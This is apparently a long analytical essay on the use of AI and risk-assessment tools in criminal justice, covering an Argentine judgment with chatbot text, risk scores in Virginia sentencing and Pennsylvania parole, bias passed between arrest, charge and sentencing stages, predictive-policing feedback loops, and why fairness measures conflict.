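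A robbery case from Argentina is harder because the appeal court objected to how the judge had used AI, not to an invented fact. *Copiar y pegar* (Giammalva Bonfigli, 2026) describes how the judge sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison in a judgment that still contained a chatbot's note offering a section "ready to copy and paste". In October 2025, an appeal court annulled the conviction and the trial. It held that the judge had not properly supervised the AI, and that nobody could trace his reasoning without a record of what he had asked it. In March 2026, the province's highest court reversed the annulment and sent the appeal to a new panel. It ruled that courts should review the reasons a judge publishes, not how he came to write them, and that using AI doesn't alone prove that he failed to decide the case himself.

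Giammalva Bonfigli points out that clerks have always drafted rulings for judges to sign, and few people think this makes the rulings invalid. A clerk knows the file and can face discipline, but some judges sign a clerk's work without reading it. He argues that the test should be whether anyone can verify that the judge critically reviewed the draft. The highest court's approach makes that difficult, because a language model can write a fluent justification without a judge's help. A saved record of the prompts and drafts would give more evidence of the judge's review, much as first drafts do for police reports.

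For verdicts, the evidence supports using AI to supply information, such as transcripts, searches and summaries that someone checks against the originals, but not to make recommendations on guilt. Guidance that the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described to the Senate similarly warns federal judges against delegating decisions to AI. Using AI to check a decision that a judge has already written also looks promising. About a tenth of the judges in the war crimes experiment gave reasons that contradicted their rulings, and a judge could ask a model to look for such mistakes. If the model raised a false alarm, she would only have to spend a few minutes rereading.

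### Virginia's risk scores at sentencing

Predictions have a more obvious place in sentencing, and several American states give judges a risk score. The scores vary a lot in quality. A review by Fazel and colleagues (2022), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, covered nine sentencing tools. In studies of more than 500 people, AUC values ranged from 0.57, which is barely better than chance, to 0.75. Very few of the studies checked calibration, so judges often can't tell whether the stated probabilities are accurate.

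The best evidence on how judges use the scores comes from Virginia, where *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied the effects of introducing them in felony sentencing. People with high scores usually have longer criminal records and would get longer sentences anyway, so comparing defendants with high and low scores would not have isolated the scores' effect.

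In a 2019 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac reported that judges gave high-scoring defendants longer sentences because of the scores, and gave low-scoring defendants shorter ones. If the scores had correctly identified the people most likely to reoffend, this change should have reduced reoffending, because more of those people would have been in prison. The researchers found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

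Virginia told its judges that the scores were meant to send fewer people to prison. Incarceration did not fall overall, according to the abstract of a talk by Stevenson (*HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote*, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2021), because some people received shorter sentences but others received longer ones. The abstract also reports racial disparities both in the scores and in how judges applied them. Judges' departures from the recommendations lengthened sentences for Black defendants. A formula can't prevent this if judges follow its lenient recommendations more readily for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same score.

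### Why youth counts both for and against a defendant

Judges in Virginia also tended to be lenient towards young defendants, even though they are more likely to reoffend. This leniency helps explain why the scores had so little effect, but it isn't necessarily a mistake.

Suppose two men, aged 19 and 45, commit a burglary together, play equal parts in it and have the same criminal record. A tool estimates the chance of reoffending at 50 per cent for the younger man and 20 per cent for the older man, and the judge can give each of them 12 or 24 months. If she cared only about risk, she would give the longer sentence to the 19-year-old. But many people think a 19-year-old is less to blame, because he is less mature and easier to lead astray. A judge who agrees might give him 12 months and the older man 24.

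She may have predicted both men's behaviour perfectly and decided that blame mattered more, but a researcher who treated her sentences as predictions would conclude that she had the men's risks the wrong way round. Stevenson and Doleac similarly read the judges' systematic departures as a sign that the judges had other objectives. The same pattern would be much better evidence of error at a release hearing, where the legal question is mainly about risk.

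A more accurate tool can't settle the disagreement. If a new model showed that the 19-year-old's risk was really 60 per cent, the risk-based case for a longer sentence would get stronger, but he would be no more to blame. Someone who puts public safety first can fairly reply that the victims of his next burglary matter too. But a legislature should decide openly whether to put public safety first, rather than leave that choice hidden in a tool that adds points for youth. The choice also affects racial groups differently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white defendants, so they receive points for youth more often.

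The criminologist Norval Morris proposed a compromise, usually called limiting retributivism. What the offender deserves sets the upper and lower limits of a sentence, and the judge may consider risk only within them. A legislature could go further and let a risk score shorten a sentence but never lengthen it. Virginia wanted fewer people in prison, yet high scores still led to longer sentences there, which suggests that this rule would be hard to enforce. Hiding the high scores wouldn't help much, since a judge who sees only low scores can guess that a missing score is high.

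### Language models as sentencing judges

A language model could in principle weigh blame as well as risk. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than individual judges' sentences were. The researchers concluded that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than human judges, because a sentence nearer the average should be nearer to any plausible right answer.

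A model can be closer to the judges' average sentence than the typical judge is and still be less accurate. Suppose five judges give 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years, for an average of 6, while a model always gives 7. The model is 1 year from the average, and the judges are on average 2.4 years from it. But if the right sentence is 3 years, the model is wrong by 4 years and the judges by an average of only 3.4. If judges are generally too harsh, a model that stays close to their average will be consistently too harsh.

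The consistency still matters, because a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge he gets. A court could achieve much of that consistency by showing the judge the range of sentences that other judges gave in similar cases.

At sentencing, AI should therefore only supply information. A risk score can help a judge find people who could safely serve their sentence outside prison, provided she also sees how well the tool is calibrated and whether youth raised the score. Wisconsin's highest court allowed a limited use of this kind in *State v. Loomis* (2016), which a later section covers. AI should not recommend a number of years, because that number would combine risk and blame, and the judge couldn't tell how much came from each.

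### Parole forecasts in Pennsylvania

By the time Mercer comes before a parole board, he may be several years older and have finished a training course. A tool that uses only his record at sentencing will miss nearly all of this. A tool that counts his behaviour in prison is more current, but it depends on prison officers' reports, which he may dispute.

Pennsylvania's parole board used random forest forecasts that Berk helped to develop and later evaluated (Berk, 2017). A random forest combines hundreds of decision trees. One tree might check whether the prisoner is under 30, then whether he has a violent conviction, then whether he broke prison rules last year, and end in a forecast. Each tree learns from a different random sample of past prisoners and is limited to a random selection of facts at each step, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. The forest's forecast is the outcome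 that the most trees predict. If 300 of 500 trees predict no arrest, 150 predict an arrest for a nonviolent crime and 50 predict one for a violent crime, the board sees a forecast of no arrest.

While the forecasts were being introduced, the board had them for some prisoners and not others, in a way that was close to random assignment. Berk found that the forecasts did not appear to change the overall release rate but did change which prisoners the board released. The board seemed to treat forecasts of violent and nonviolent crime differently. On balance, the evidence also suggested that the forecasts reduced rearrests for both kinds of crime. That result is less certain because it comes from a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases on either side of a cut-off and needs more assumptions than a randomised trial.

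This is a better result than Virginia's, perhaps partly because parole and sentencing are different decisions. A parole board that mainly wants to know who will commit a violent crime has less reason to reject a forecast of violent crime than a sentencing judge, who may think the defendant deserves a lighter sentence. The forecasts also separated violent crime from other crime, which a single risk score does not. But the evidence comes from one board, and a developer of the tool produced it.

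The approach doesn't seem to have spread. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi looked for advanced machine learning in real use for predicting crime and could identify only Pennsylvania's system. They suggest opacity may be one reason. The gain in accuracy may also be small, because studies disagree about whether machine learning beats older methods when the data consist of a few simple facts such as age and criminal record.

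The forecasts are also weakest for the prisoners the public worries about most, those who committed the most serious crimes. Boards rarely release them, so there is little data on how such prisoners behave after release, a problem known as selective labels.

The evidence supports letting AI make recommendations on parole, but not on verdicts or sentences. A forecast of low risk could bring a prisoner before the board sooner, and a forecast of high risk could get him a longer hearing with a lawyer, where he can correct the record and show what has changed. Louisiana instead uses its scores to keep some prisoners from reaching the board at all. Pennsylvania's results don't support this practice, because its board still made the decisions and could release someone despite a forecast of high risk.

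## How early decisions shape later ones

A parole board that reads Mercer's file sees him largely through decisions other people made years earlier. A detective picked him from a list of faces, an officer wrote the arrest report, and a prosecutor chose burglary over trespass. If one of those decisions was wrong or biased, the board may repeat the mistake even if its members are careful and its risk tool is accurate.

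Early decisions affect later ones in five ways. They filter cases, so only some go on to the next stage. They create records, so an arrest or conviction becomes an input to a later score. A later official may trust an earlier report and accept it as fact. Decisions also have consequences in people's lives, such as losing a job because of a stay in jail. The results of one prediction are also fed back as data for the next.

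### Filtering

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people behave identically, but officials at every stage are slightly harsher on the second group, so its rate at each stage is a tenth higher.

| Stage | Group 1: rate | Group 1: people left | Group 2: rate | Group 2: people left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 20% | 200 | 22% | 220 |
| Charge | 60% | 120 | 66% | 145 |
| Conviction | 40% | 48 | 44% | 64 |
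| Prison | 30% | 14 | 33% | 21 |

The gaps multiply, so the second group ends up with 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.46 times as many prisoners. This is an unwarranted disparity, a difference in how two groups are treated when their members have the same underlying risk or conduct. A researcher who looked only at sentencing would compare 30 per cent with 33 per cent and correctly conclude that the judges' bias was small, but would miss the larger disparity across the whole system.

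Making one stage fair removes only the disparity that stage adds. If prosecutors charged 60 per cent of both groups, the ratio would fall to 1.33, but they would still receive 20 more people from the second group than from the first. To offset the arrest gap, they would have to charge about 54.5 per cent of the second group, which would leave 120 people charged in each. To offset the later gaps as well, the rate for the second group would have to fall to about 45 per cent.

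A prosecutor could reach a charging rate of 54.5 per cent without treating anyone more leniently because of race. If the 20 extra arrests were weak cases and she recognised them, she could reject those 20 and charge 60 per cent of the other 200. But she may have only the arrest reports written by the officers who made the weak arrests.

### Records

In the earlier logistic regression example, Mercer had a 14 per cent chance of missing court. A pending charge would have raised the estimate to 20 per cent. A charge needs only probable cause, and prosecutors might drop it a month later. His score would then go back down, but he might already have spent that month in jail.

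Convictions stay on the record much longer. In the two-group example, 64 people in the second group have a new conviction, compared with 48 in the first. A tool that counts convictions will rate more of the second group as high risk, although the groups behave alike. If police keep arresting the second group more often, the new arrests will seem to confirm the scores, and the tool may look well calibrated.

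Punishment may also change what a risk score measures. In *Compounding Injustice*, an undergraduate thesis, Laufer (2019) used Philadelphia court records and found evidence that incarceration makes later convictions more likely, even after controlling for the usual risk factors. If so, part of a former prisoner's high score reflects the effect of his imprisonment. The evidence is not strong, because judges may have imprisoned people who were already riskier in ways the records don't show.

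Some prosecutors are suspicious of criminal records and rely on them less than a formula would. *Prosecutors, Race, and the Criminal Pipeline* (Shaffer, 2023) examined 336,000 North Carolina court records from 2010 to 2019. Each additional past conviction raised the chance of a prison sentence by 9.0 percentage points for white defendants and 7.2 points for Black defendants with similar charges and records. In one pair of cases from July 2017, a white man and a Black man with the same past convictions faced separate charges of breaking and entering. The white man's charge remained a felony, and he went to prison for eight months. The prosecutor reduced the Black man's charge to a misdemeanour, and the man got six months of probation.

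Shaffer also surveyed prosecutors about the causes of racial disparities. Those who blamed bias more than differences in conduct accounted for all of this discount. Most of them answered in the months after the murder of George Floyd, when some may have felt pressure to mention bias, but that pressure couldn't have affected how they had handled earlier cases. Shaffer estimates that racial disparities in North Carolina's prison rates would have been 20 per cent larger in 2019 if the state had required prosecutors to treat similar files equally. A points formula does treat them equally, so a state that replaced these prosecutors' judgement with one might widen the gap.

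The white man in that pair of cases could still fairly object. Nobody showed that his record was more reliable than the other man's, and race is a crude guide to which records overstate what someone did. How each past conviction began would be a better guide. Over the decade, the discount grew mainly for past drug and weapon offences, where the case often begins when an officer decides to stop someone, and hardly changed for offences that a victim or witness usually reports. A prosecutor could apply that distinction to defendants of any race, but most scoring formulas have no input for it.

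### Trust in police reports

To measure how much police bias prosecutors pass on, researchers would ideally give some prosecutors a second, unbiased account of each arrest. Harrington and Shaffer (2026) came close to this in *Learning About Police Bias* by studying the spread of police body cameras in North Carolina. One prosecutor told them about an officer who justified a stop by claiming a man was making "furtive movements", when the footage showed him just sitting there.

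Counties adopted the cameras at different times between 2014 and 2019, mostly depending on when they could pay for them. The researchers compared changes in arrest and incarceration rates in counties that adopted cameras with changes over the same years in counties that hadn't. The two groups' rates had moved in parallel before the cameras arrived, which makes it more likely that the cameras caused the later difference.

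Cameras reduced the yearly rate of new prison sentences for Black residents by 10.5 per cent, or about 29 per 100,000. The rate for white residents hardly changed, so the gap shrank by about 14 per cent. Only about a sixth of the effect came through arrests. Police arrested about 7 per cent fewer Black residents, but nearly all of that drop was in minor charges that almost never lead to prison. The rest of the effect came after arrest, when prosecutors and judges handled the cases differently.

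These figures count prison sentences per resident, because filtering can make a rate per arrest misleading. Suppose police make 100 arrests and 10 of the people arrested go to prison. If cameras then prevent 20 trivial arrests, the same 10 prisoners come from 80 arrests, and the rate per arrest rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent although nobody is worse off. Harrington and Shaffer suggest this may be why an earlier study in Virginia, which measured outcomes per arrest, found that cameras had little effect on incarceration.

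Their model shows how a prosecutor with no racial bias of her own can still pass on bias from the police. Suppose two groups behave alike, but police reports make the second group's offences look *b* points more serious. She takes a share *α* of the reports at face value, and in those cases she passes on the whole bias. In the others she tries to correct for it, but wrongly believes that *m* of the points reflect real behaviour. On average, she will overrate the seriousness of the second group's offences by

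*αb* + (1 − *α*)*m*

points. If *b* is 10, *m* is 2 and *α* is 0.58, the error is 6.6 points. For a more sceptical prosecutor with an *α* of 0.2, it is 3.6 points. Video can help in two ways, by giving her a reason to doubt the report in front of her and by correcting her beliefs about all the others.

Researchers surveyed 203 prosecutors and linked them to 505,787 cases. On average, the prosecutors said they felt certain about what the defendant had done in 58 per cent of cases after reading only the police report. Before cameras arrived, prosecutors who felt certain more often had larger racial gaps in incarceration than colleagues who handled similar cases. The gap was an estimated 1.5 percentage points larger for a prosecutor who was always certain than for one who never was, a difference equal to about half the average gap. After cameras arrived, prosecutors who trusted the police report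 had gaps about as small as those of the most sceptical prosecutors before.

Greater prejudice among the trusting prosecutors would not easily explain this pattern. Their trust made a difference only in drug, weapon and public order cases, which usually start with the police, and not in violent and property cases, where a victim or witness can give another account.

Prosecutors with more years of exposure to cameras also trusted reports less and blamed more of the racial disparities on bias. Harrington and Shaffer estimate that this learning accounts for about a quarter of the cameras' effect on incarceration disparities. This is the weakest of their main figures because it assumes that the prosecutors' beliefs caused the differences in their cases, and the survey took place in 2020, after the cases had ended. Cameras may also have led officers to write more accurate reports, so the study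 can't fully separate the effect of better reports from the effect of more careful reading.

Before cameras, four more years in the job was associated with a 1.1-point increase in the racial gap among the most trusting third of prosecutors, but there was no such increase among the others. Prosecutors who believe biased reports seem to learn from them, much as a model learns from biased data. Software that recommended charges from police reports alone would probably behave like the most trusting prosecutors, because it would have nothing to compare the reports with.

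### Whether prosecutors widen or narrow the gap

Prosecutors may also add their own bias or deliberately make up for bias in policing. Harrington and Shaffer (2025), in *Brokers of Bias in the Criminal System*, looked for both in North Carolina, where a slightly longer criminal history can push a defendant over the threshold for mandatory prison. A prosecutor can avoid this by reducing the charge, so the researchers compared who benefited from such reductions.

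In 1995, Black defendants were less likely than white defendants to get a reduction that kept them out of prison, but by 2019 they were more likely to. Prosecutors thus went from adding to the disparity they inherited to offsetting some of it. The change came from the kinds of arrests that police typically initiate and, according to Shaffer's summary of the work, did not appear in the kinds that victims typically initiate. This suggests that prosecutors had grown more skeptical of police decisions about whom to stop.

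Individual prosecutors also differ a great deal. *Gatekeepers of Disparities* (Harrington and Shaffer, 2026) found that a prosecutor one standard deviation below the average reduced the racial gap in incarceration by 1.3 percentage points, or roughly 40 per cent. Black prosecutors and Democrats reduced the gap on average, but most of the variation was among prosecutors of the same race and party.

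A charging tool trained on past decisions would learn an average of all these habits, which would depend on the years its data covered. Training on records from the late 1990s would lead it to widen the gap. Recent records might lead it to narrow the gap, but only if its inputs included the defendant's race or how the arrest began.

### Consequences of detention

Detention puts pressure on people to plead guilty. Suppose Mercer is in jail and his trial is three months away. The prosecutor offers him a plea to trespass, with a sentence that would let him go home next week. Even if he expects to win at trial, he would spend three more months in jail waiting for it. If the judge had released him, he could have turned down the offer and waited at home.

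*Examining the causal effect of pretrial detention on case outcomes* (Koppel, Bergin and colleagues, 2022) measured this pressure in about 80,000 New York City cases from 2016. Of the defendants who spent any time in detention, 74 per cent pleaded guilty, compared with 49 per cent of those released. Some of that difference could arise because judges detain people with longer records or stronger evidence against them. The researchers therefore used the earlier method of comparing strict and lenient judges who get their cases more or less by chance. The 63 judges detained between 18 and 51 per cent of defendants.

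In an invented example, a strict judge detains 50 of 100 defendants, and a lenient judge detains 20 of 100 similar ones. If 60 of the strict judge's defendants plead guilty and 53 of the lenient judge's do, then 30 extra detentions produced 7 extra pleas, or about 23 per cent. The real estimate is the same size. Detention raised the chance of a guilty plea by 23 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. It also raised the chance of a jail or prison sentence by 35 points.

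Research elsewhere points the same way. *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2016) used the same kind of comparison in Philadelphia and Miami. According to a summary from the American Economic Association, release lowered the chance of a guilty plea by 10.8 percentage points and the chance of being found guilty by 14 percentage points. The Council on Criminal Justice summarises work by St. Louis (2023) in which detained people had 104 per cent higher odds of pleading guilty on average. The difference in probability is smaller than the difference in odds. If half of released defendants plead guilty, for example, about 67 per cent of detained defendants do.

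This makes false positives at the release stage more harmful. In the invented court from the first section, a tool marked 200 people as high risk, and 140 of them were not rearrested. If the court had jailed those 140 and the New York estimate applied to them, about 32 more of them would have pleaded guilty. Those convictions would then have raised their scores the next time police arrested them. The calculation is rough because the estimate is for people whom some judges would detain and others would release, and those 140 might respond differently.

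Detention can do lasting damage even without a conviction. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research describes a review of cases in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, in which judges had granted prosecutors' requests for detention. Prosecutors later dropped 37 per cent of these cases, after the accused had spent a median of 120 days in jail. Dobbie and Yang (2021) found that detention made people nearly 10 percentage points less likely to be employed. Some risk tools count unemployment as a risk factor, so a judge's decision to detain someone before trial can raise that person's risk score at sentencing.

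Courts have to weigh these harms against the benefits of detention. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found that detention reduced missed court dates and crime before trial, since people in jail have little opportunity for either. They detected no effect on crime in the longer run. DeMichele, Silver and Labrecque (2025), in *Locked up and awaiting trial*, studied three jail systems and estimated that a week or more in detention raised the odds of a missed court date or a new arrest by roughly 50 per cent. Their study didn't rely on random assignment to judges, so hidden differences between the people detained and those released may explain some of the increase. Neither study found that detention makes people less likely to offend after release.

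### Feedback in crime prediction

Police find more crime where they look for it. This matters when a program uses police records to decide where they should look next.

Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a month. Police normally discover 10 in each, but they discover 20 in a district that gets an extra patrol. One month, by chance, they record 11 offences in the first district and 10 in the second. A program that assigns the extra patrol by recorded offences sends it to the first district, and the next month police record 20 offences there and 10 in the other. The patrol stays because the first district now appears to have twice as much drug crime, although offending has not changed in either district.

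Dropping old data doesn't solve the problem. PredPol set its parameters from the previous 180 days of crime data, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026). After 180 days, the month that started the error would be gone, but all the data would date from when the patrol was in the first district.

How police respond to a forecast matters as much as the forecast itself. If they divided the extra patrol's time in proportion to recorded offences, the first district would get about 52 per cent of it. Police would then record about 15.2 offences there and 14.8 in the other district, and the gap would keep shrinking. The error lasts when the top-ranked district gets all of the extra patrol's time. *FairSense* (2025), a study of how unfairness develops over time, models a rule closer to this, which sends extra police to the 50 highest-ranked places.

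The type of crime matters too. Most burglary victims call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, but hardly anyone reports their own drug possession. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns that arrests are a poor measure of offending and that programs which rely on them can keep sending officers to the same places. Earthquake forecasting, which inspired one common method of crime prediction, doesn't have this problem, because seismographs detect earthquakes everywhere.

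*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) tested this feedback loop with data from Baltimore. Feedback led the simulated police to concentrate in certain neighbourhoods. The predictive program was fairer and more accurate than ordinary hotspot policing, which sends officers to places with a lot of past crime, but in most scenarios its bias grew faster. A city that compared the two for only a few weeks could therefore choose the program for its fairness and accuracy and miss the faster growth in bias.

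Which neighbourhoods suffer depends on the data and the program. In an earlier simulation, Lum and Isaac found that predictive policing in Oakland would concentrate on Black neighbourhoods. The Baltimore study didn't find a consistent bias of that kind. When the program used all crime records, places as different as Sandtown-Winchester and Canton could appear to have more crime than they did. Both studies are simulations, so their results depend on the researchers' assumptions about crime and policing.

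Tools that assess individuals' risk can learn from the same distorted records. After police in North Carolina began using body cameras, they stopped making some minor arrests of Black residents. A tool trained on earlier data to predict any new arrest would have learned from the arrests that officers no longer thought worth making on camera. A tool that predicted violent crime would probably have been less affected, because victims and witnesses report much of it.

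### Dividing a disparity between stages

To decide where to act, a government needs to know how much each stage contributes. In the two-group example, police arrest and prosecutors charge 12 per cent of the first group and 14.52 per cent of the second, a gap of 2.52 percentage points. It can be split like this:

gap = (difference in arrest rates × group 1's charging rate) + (group 2's arrest rate × difference in charging rates)

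The arrest part is 2 × 0.60 = 1.2 points and the charging part is 22 × 0.06 = 1.32 points, so arrests account for 48 per cent of the gap. An equally valid formula uses group 2's charging rate in the arrest part and group 1's arrest rate in the charging part, which gives arrests a 52 per cent share. The share due to arrests is therefore a range, even when every number is known exactly.

In practice, the hard part is finding out whether the two groups behave alike. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, developed a way to test this in Michigan's child protection service. Child protection has different aims from criminal justice, so their method is more useful here than their numbers. A screener answers a call about suspected abuse or neglect and decides whether to pass it on to an investigator, who visits the family and decides whether to seek foster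 care for the child.

The researchers wanted to compare Black and white children who faced the same risk at home, but they could not observe what would have happened at home to children in foster care, which is the selective labels problem again. Michigan gives each call to the screener who has waited longest, so every screener gets a similar mix of children. Some screeners' calls almost never lead to foster care, so nearly all of those children stay at home and researchers can see what happens to them. From these cases, the researchers estimated that 12.9 per cent of Black children and 14.1 per cent of white children would face a new investigation within six months if they stayed at home.

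They used those rates to compare decisions about children with the same outcome at home, and found that calls about Black children were 55 per cent more likely to end in foster care. Screeners accounted for 13 to 19 per cent of this gap and investigators for the rest. The investigators widened the gap even though they had more time than the screeners and nearly all the same information. A later, more careful review doesn't necessarily correct an earlier bias.

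The study also shows how a gap can be closed in the wrong direction. Among children who would not have faced another investigation if left at home, the gap between Black and white children in foster care placement was about half a percentage point. Among those who would have, 8.5 per cent of the Black children and 4.5 per cent of the white children went into foster care. Earlier research in Michigan found that foster care tended to help children in such cases, so the white children may have had too little protection. Similarly, if judges detain one group more often than another with the same risk, that alone doesn't show whether they are too harsh on the first or too lenient with the second.

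This method would be difficult to use for a whole criminal case. Many courts assign judges more or less at random, and some prosecutors' offices rotate cases among their lawyers, but police don't meet suspects at random. They also keep few records of the people they decide not to stop or arrest. Researchers could use the method to estimate how much of a disparity came from prosecutors and how much from judges, but the share that began with the police would be much harder to measure.

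### Why a second AI check may add little

A second AI that reviews the case later can catch the first AI's early mistakes only to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for how much extra reviewers help when a panel averages their judgements. Suppose each reviewer's bias varies by the same amount, with variance σ², and any two reviewers' biases have a correlation of *r*. The average of *k* reviewers then has a bias with variance σ²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*]. For independent reviewers, it would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal shows that the panel reduces bias as well as

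*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent reviewers. Twelve reviewers with a correlation of 0.9 are worth only about 1.1. Averaging still removes most of their random errors, so they will seem consistent while being nearly as biased as one person. The formula is also generous, since a bias that all reviewers have in common doesn't shrink at all.

The next table applies the formula to two reviewers. The last column uses ordinary probability to show how often both would be wrong about the same case if each were wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and their mistakes had the same correlation.

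| Correlation (*r*) | Independent reviewers they are worth | Cases in 1,000 that both get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 55 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 91 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 |

Arbuzov's examples come from fields such as hiring, peer review and machine learning, so applying the formula to criminal cases is an inference. The formula also describes reviewers who average their opinions, whereas officials in a criminal case usually act one after another. But the main point should still apply. If a prosecutor's office and a court use the same model to assess the same facts, a bias in the model will affect both decisions, and the court's check will do almost nothing to correct it.

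Buying the second tool from another company may not help much if both tools use the same file. Suppose Mercer's arrest report wrongly states that he ran from the police. A charging tool and a release tool could both count this against him, even if they work in completely different ways. Robert Dillon's photo array failed for a similar reason. The software had picked him because he looked like the man in the footage, so the witness was likely to make the same mistake. Arbuzov notes that language models from different developers also tend to make some of the same errors.

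Tools don't always agree, though. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) describes an Iowa case in which one tool rated a man named Gordon a high risk for another sexual offence and a second tool rated him average. Part of the difference may come from the labels, because one tool has three categories and the other has five. Still, a judge can learn from such a disagreement that a score depends on the choices of the tool's designers. She learns much less from agreement between two tools that count the same past convictions.

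A good second check needs information that the first one didn't use. Body cameras gave North Carolina's prosecutors an account that the arresting officer hadn't written. Prosecutors could lose some of that benefit if the same AI writes the police report from the camera's audio and summarises the recording for them. Any word the AI transcribed wrongly would appear in both documents, and a prosecutor would have to play the recording to notice.

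Before paying for a second tool, an agency can test whether it catches the first tool's errors. The agency could collect 100 cases that the first tool is known to have got wrong and count how many the second gets right. If the second tool corrects only five, the agency would do better to spend the money on someone to watch the video, even if the tool is right in 95 per cent of all cases.

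## Reducing bias at each stage and across the whole process

The simplest plan for a fair criminal process is to make each stage fair separately. Police would check their arrests, prosecutors their charges and judges their release orders. Whether this works depends on how each of them defines fairness.

### Whether fair stages make a fair process

*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) studies decisions made in stages, such as choosing whom to interview and then whom to hire. It compares groups only among people who deserve the final result. At a release hearing, those would be the people who would return to court.

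Suppose a court clerk screens defendants for early release and a judge makes the decision. Among defendants who would return to court, the clerk passes Northside residents 1.2 times as often as Southside residents. Among those the clerk passes, the judge releases Northside residents 1.1 times as often. Northside residents who would return are therefore 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32 times as likely to be released as their Southside counterparts. The ratios multiply because the chance of release is the chance of passing the clerk times the chance that the judge then grants release. If both ratios are 1, the whole process is fair by this measure.

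This guarantee requires the clerk to be fair among people who would return to court. But she is more likely to have her own target, such as proof of a fixed address. In this invented example, she and the judge each apply one rule to everyone.

| People who would come back to court | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 100 |
| Those with proof of address | 90 | 60 |
| Those the clerk passes (80% of people with proof) | 72 | 48 |
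| Those the judge releases (75% of people passed) | 54 | 36 |

The clerk and the judge would each pass an audit of their own stage, but Northside residents are 1.5 times as likely to go home. The judge can't close this gap even if she notices it. If she released all 48 Southside residents who reached her, that would still be fewer than the 54 released from Northside. Bower and colleagues similarly warn that a later stage may be unable to make up for an unfair earlier one.

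They think a shared target is reasonable when one organisation controls every stage, but no single organisation controls a criminal case. Police need only probable cause for an arrest, and they often have to act before most of the evidence exists. But a police force can count how many of its arrests in each neighbourhood end in dismissal, and so measure itself against the standard applied later in the case as well as its own.

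In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) use a different standard, which requires similar people to have similar chances. They prove that two stages can each meet this standard and still produce unfairness of any size when combined. Suppose a prosecutor's office has time to consider one police station's cases for diversion each week, and chooses the station by lottery. The reviewer offers diversion to everyone in Northside's cases and nobody in Southside's. The lottery gives every defendant the same chance of a review, and the reviewer treats everyone considered that week alike. An auditor who checked the lottery and each week's decisions separately would find nothing wrong, even though only Northside defendants are ever offered diversion.

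A more realistic example involves no bad intentions. A drug court with one free place a day might give it to the most suitable person on that day's list. If Mercer's list always includes someone more suitable, he never gets a place, while an equally suitable man on a quieter day does. Dwork and colleagues show that the early stage can prevent this by placing similar people in similar groups, which here means mixing the lists. Whoever draws up the lists would need to know roughly how the court compares people, but not its exact rule.

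Requiring fairness at every stage can also make selection less precise. In *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019) assume that all stages share one target, so fair stages do add up to a fair result. They compared requiring fairness at every stage with requiring it only at the end, using three datasets, one of them about criminal defendants, and splitting each artificially into two stages. Selection was up to 1.6 times as precise when fairness was required only at the end. For a diversion programme with 100 places, that could mean choosing 80 people who go on to succeed instead of 50. Early decisions rest on few facts, so forcing a balance then can exclude good candidates whom a later reviewer would have recognised.

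However, the selection that was fair only at the end could have gaps between groups of up to 60 percentage points at the first stage. An employer might accept that, because a rejected applicant loses only an interview. But an unfair arrest can put someone in jail for a night, and a prosecutor's later leniency can't undo that. Extra precision is therefore a poor reason to tolerate bias in arrests, though it is a better reason for flexibility when the early stage is only a review of files.

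### Why a tool cannot be fair by every measure

Even one stage can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. In 2016 ProPublica found that COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, had rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants among those who were not rearrested within two years. Critics of the analysis replied that the tool was calibrated, so a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both findings can be true at once, as another invented example shows.

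| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rearrested | 200 (20%) | 300 (30%) |
| Rated high risk | 200, of whom 80 rearrested (40%) | 600, of whom 240 rearrested (40%) |
| Rated low risk | 800, of whom 120 rearrested (15%) | 400, of whom 60 rearrested (15%) |
| False positives among those not rearrested | 120 of 800 (15%) | 360 of 700 (51%) |
| False negatives among those rearrested | 120 of 200 (60%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |

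The tool is perfectly calibrated, since "high risk" means a 40 per cent chance of rearrest in both places. Yet a harmless person from Southside is more than three times as likely to get that label as a harmless person from the other place.

A better tool wouldn't remove the conflict unless it made no mistakes. Let *p* be the base rate, *m* the false negative rate, and *v* the share of high-risk people who are rearrested. The tool correctly marks *p*(1 − *m*) of the group, and for each of those people it wrongly marks (1 − *v*)/*v* others. Dividing by the share who are not rearrested gives

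false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If *v* and *m* are the same for two groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must differ. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) credits Kleinberg and colleagues and, separately, Chouldechova with proving conflicts of this kind.

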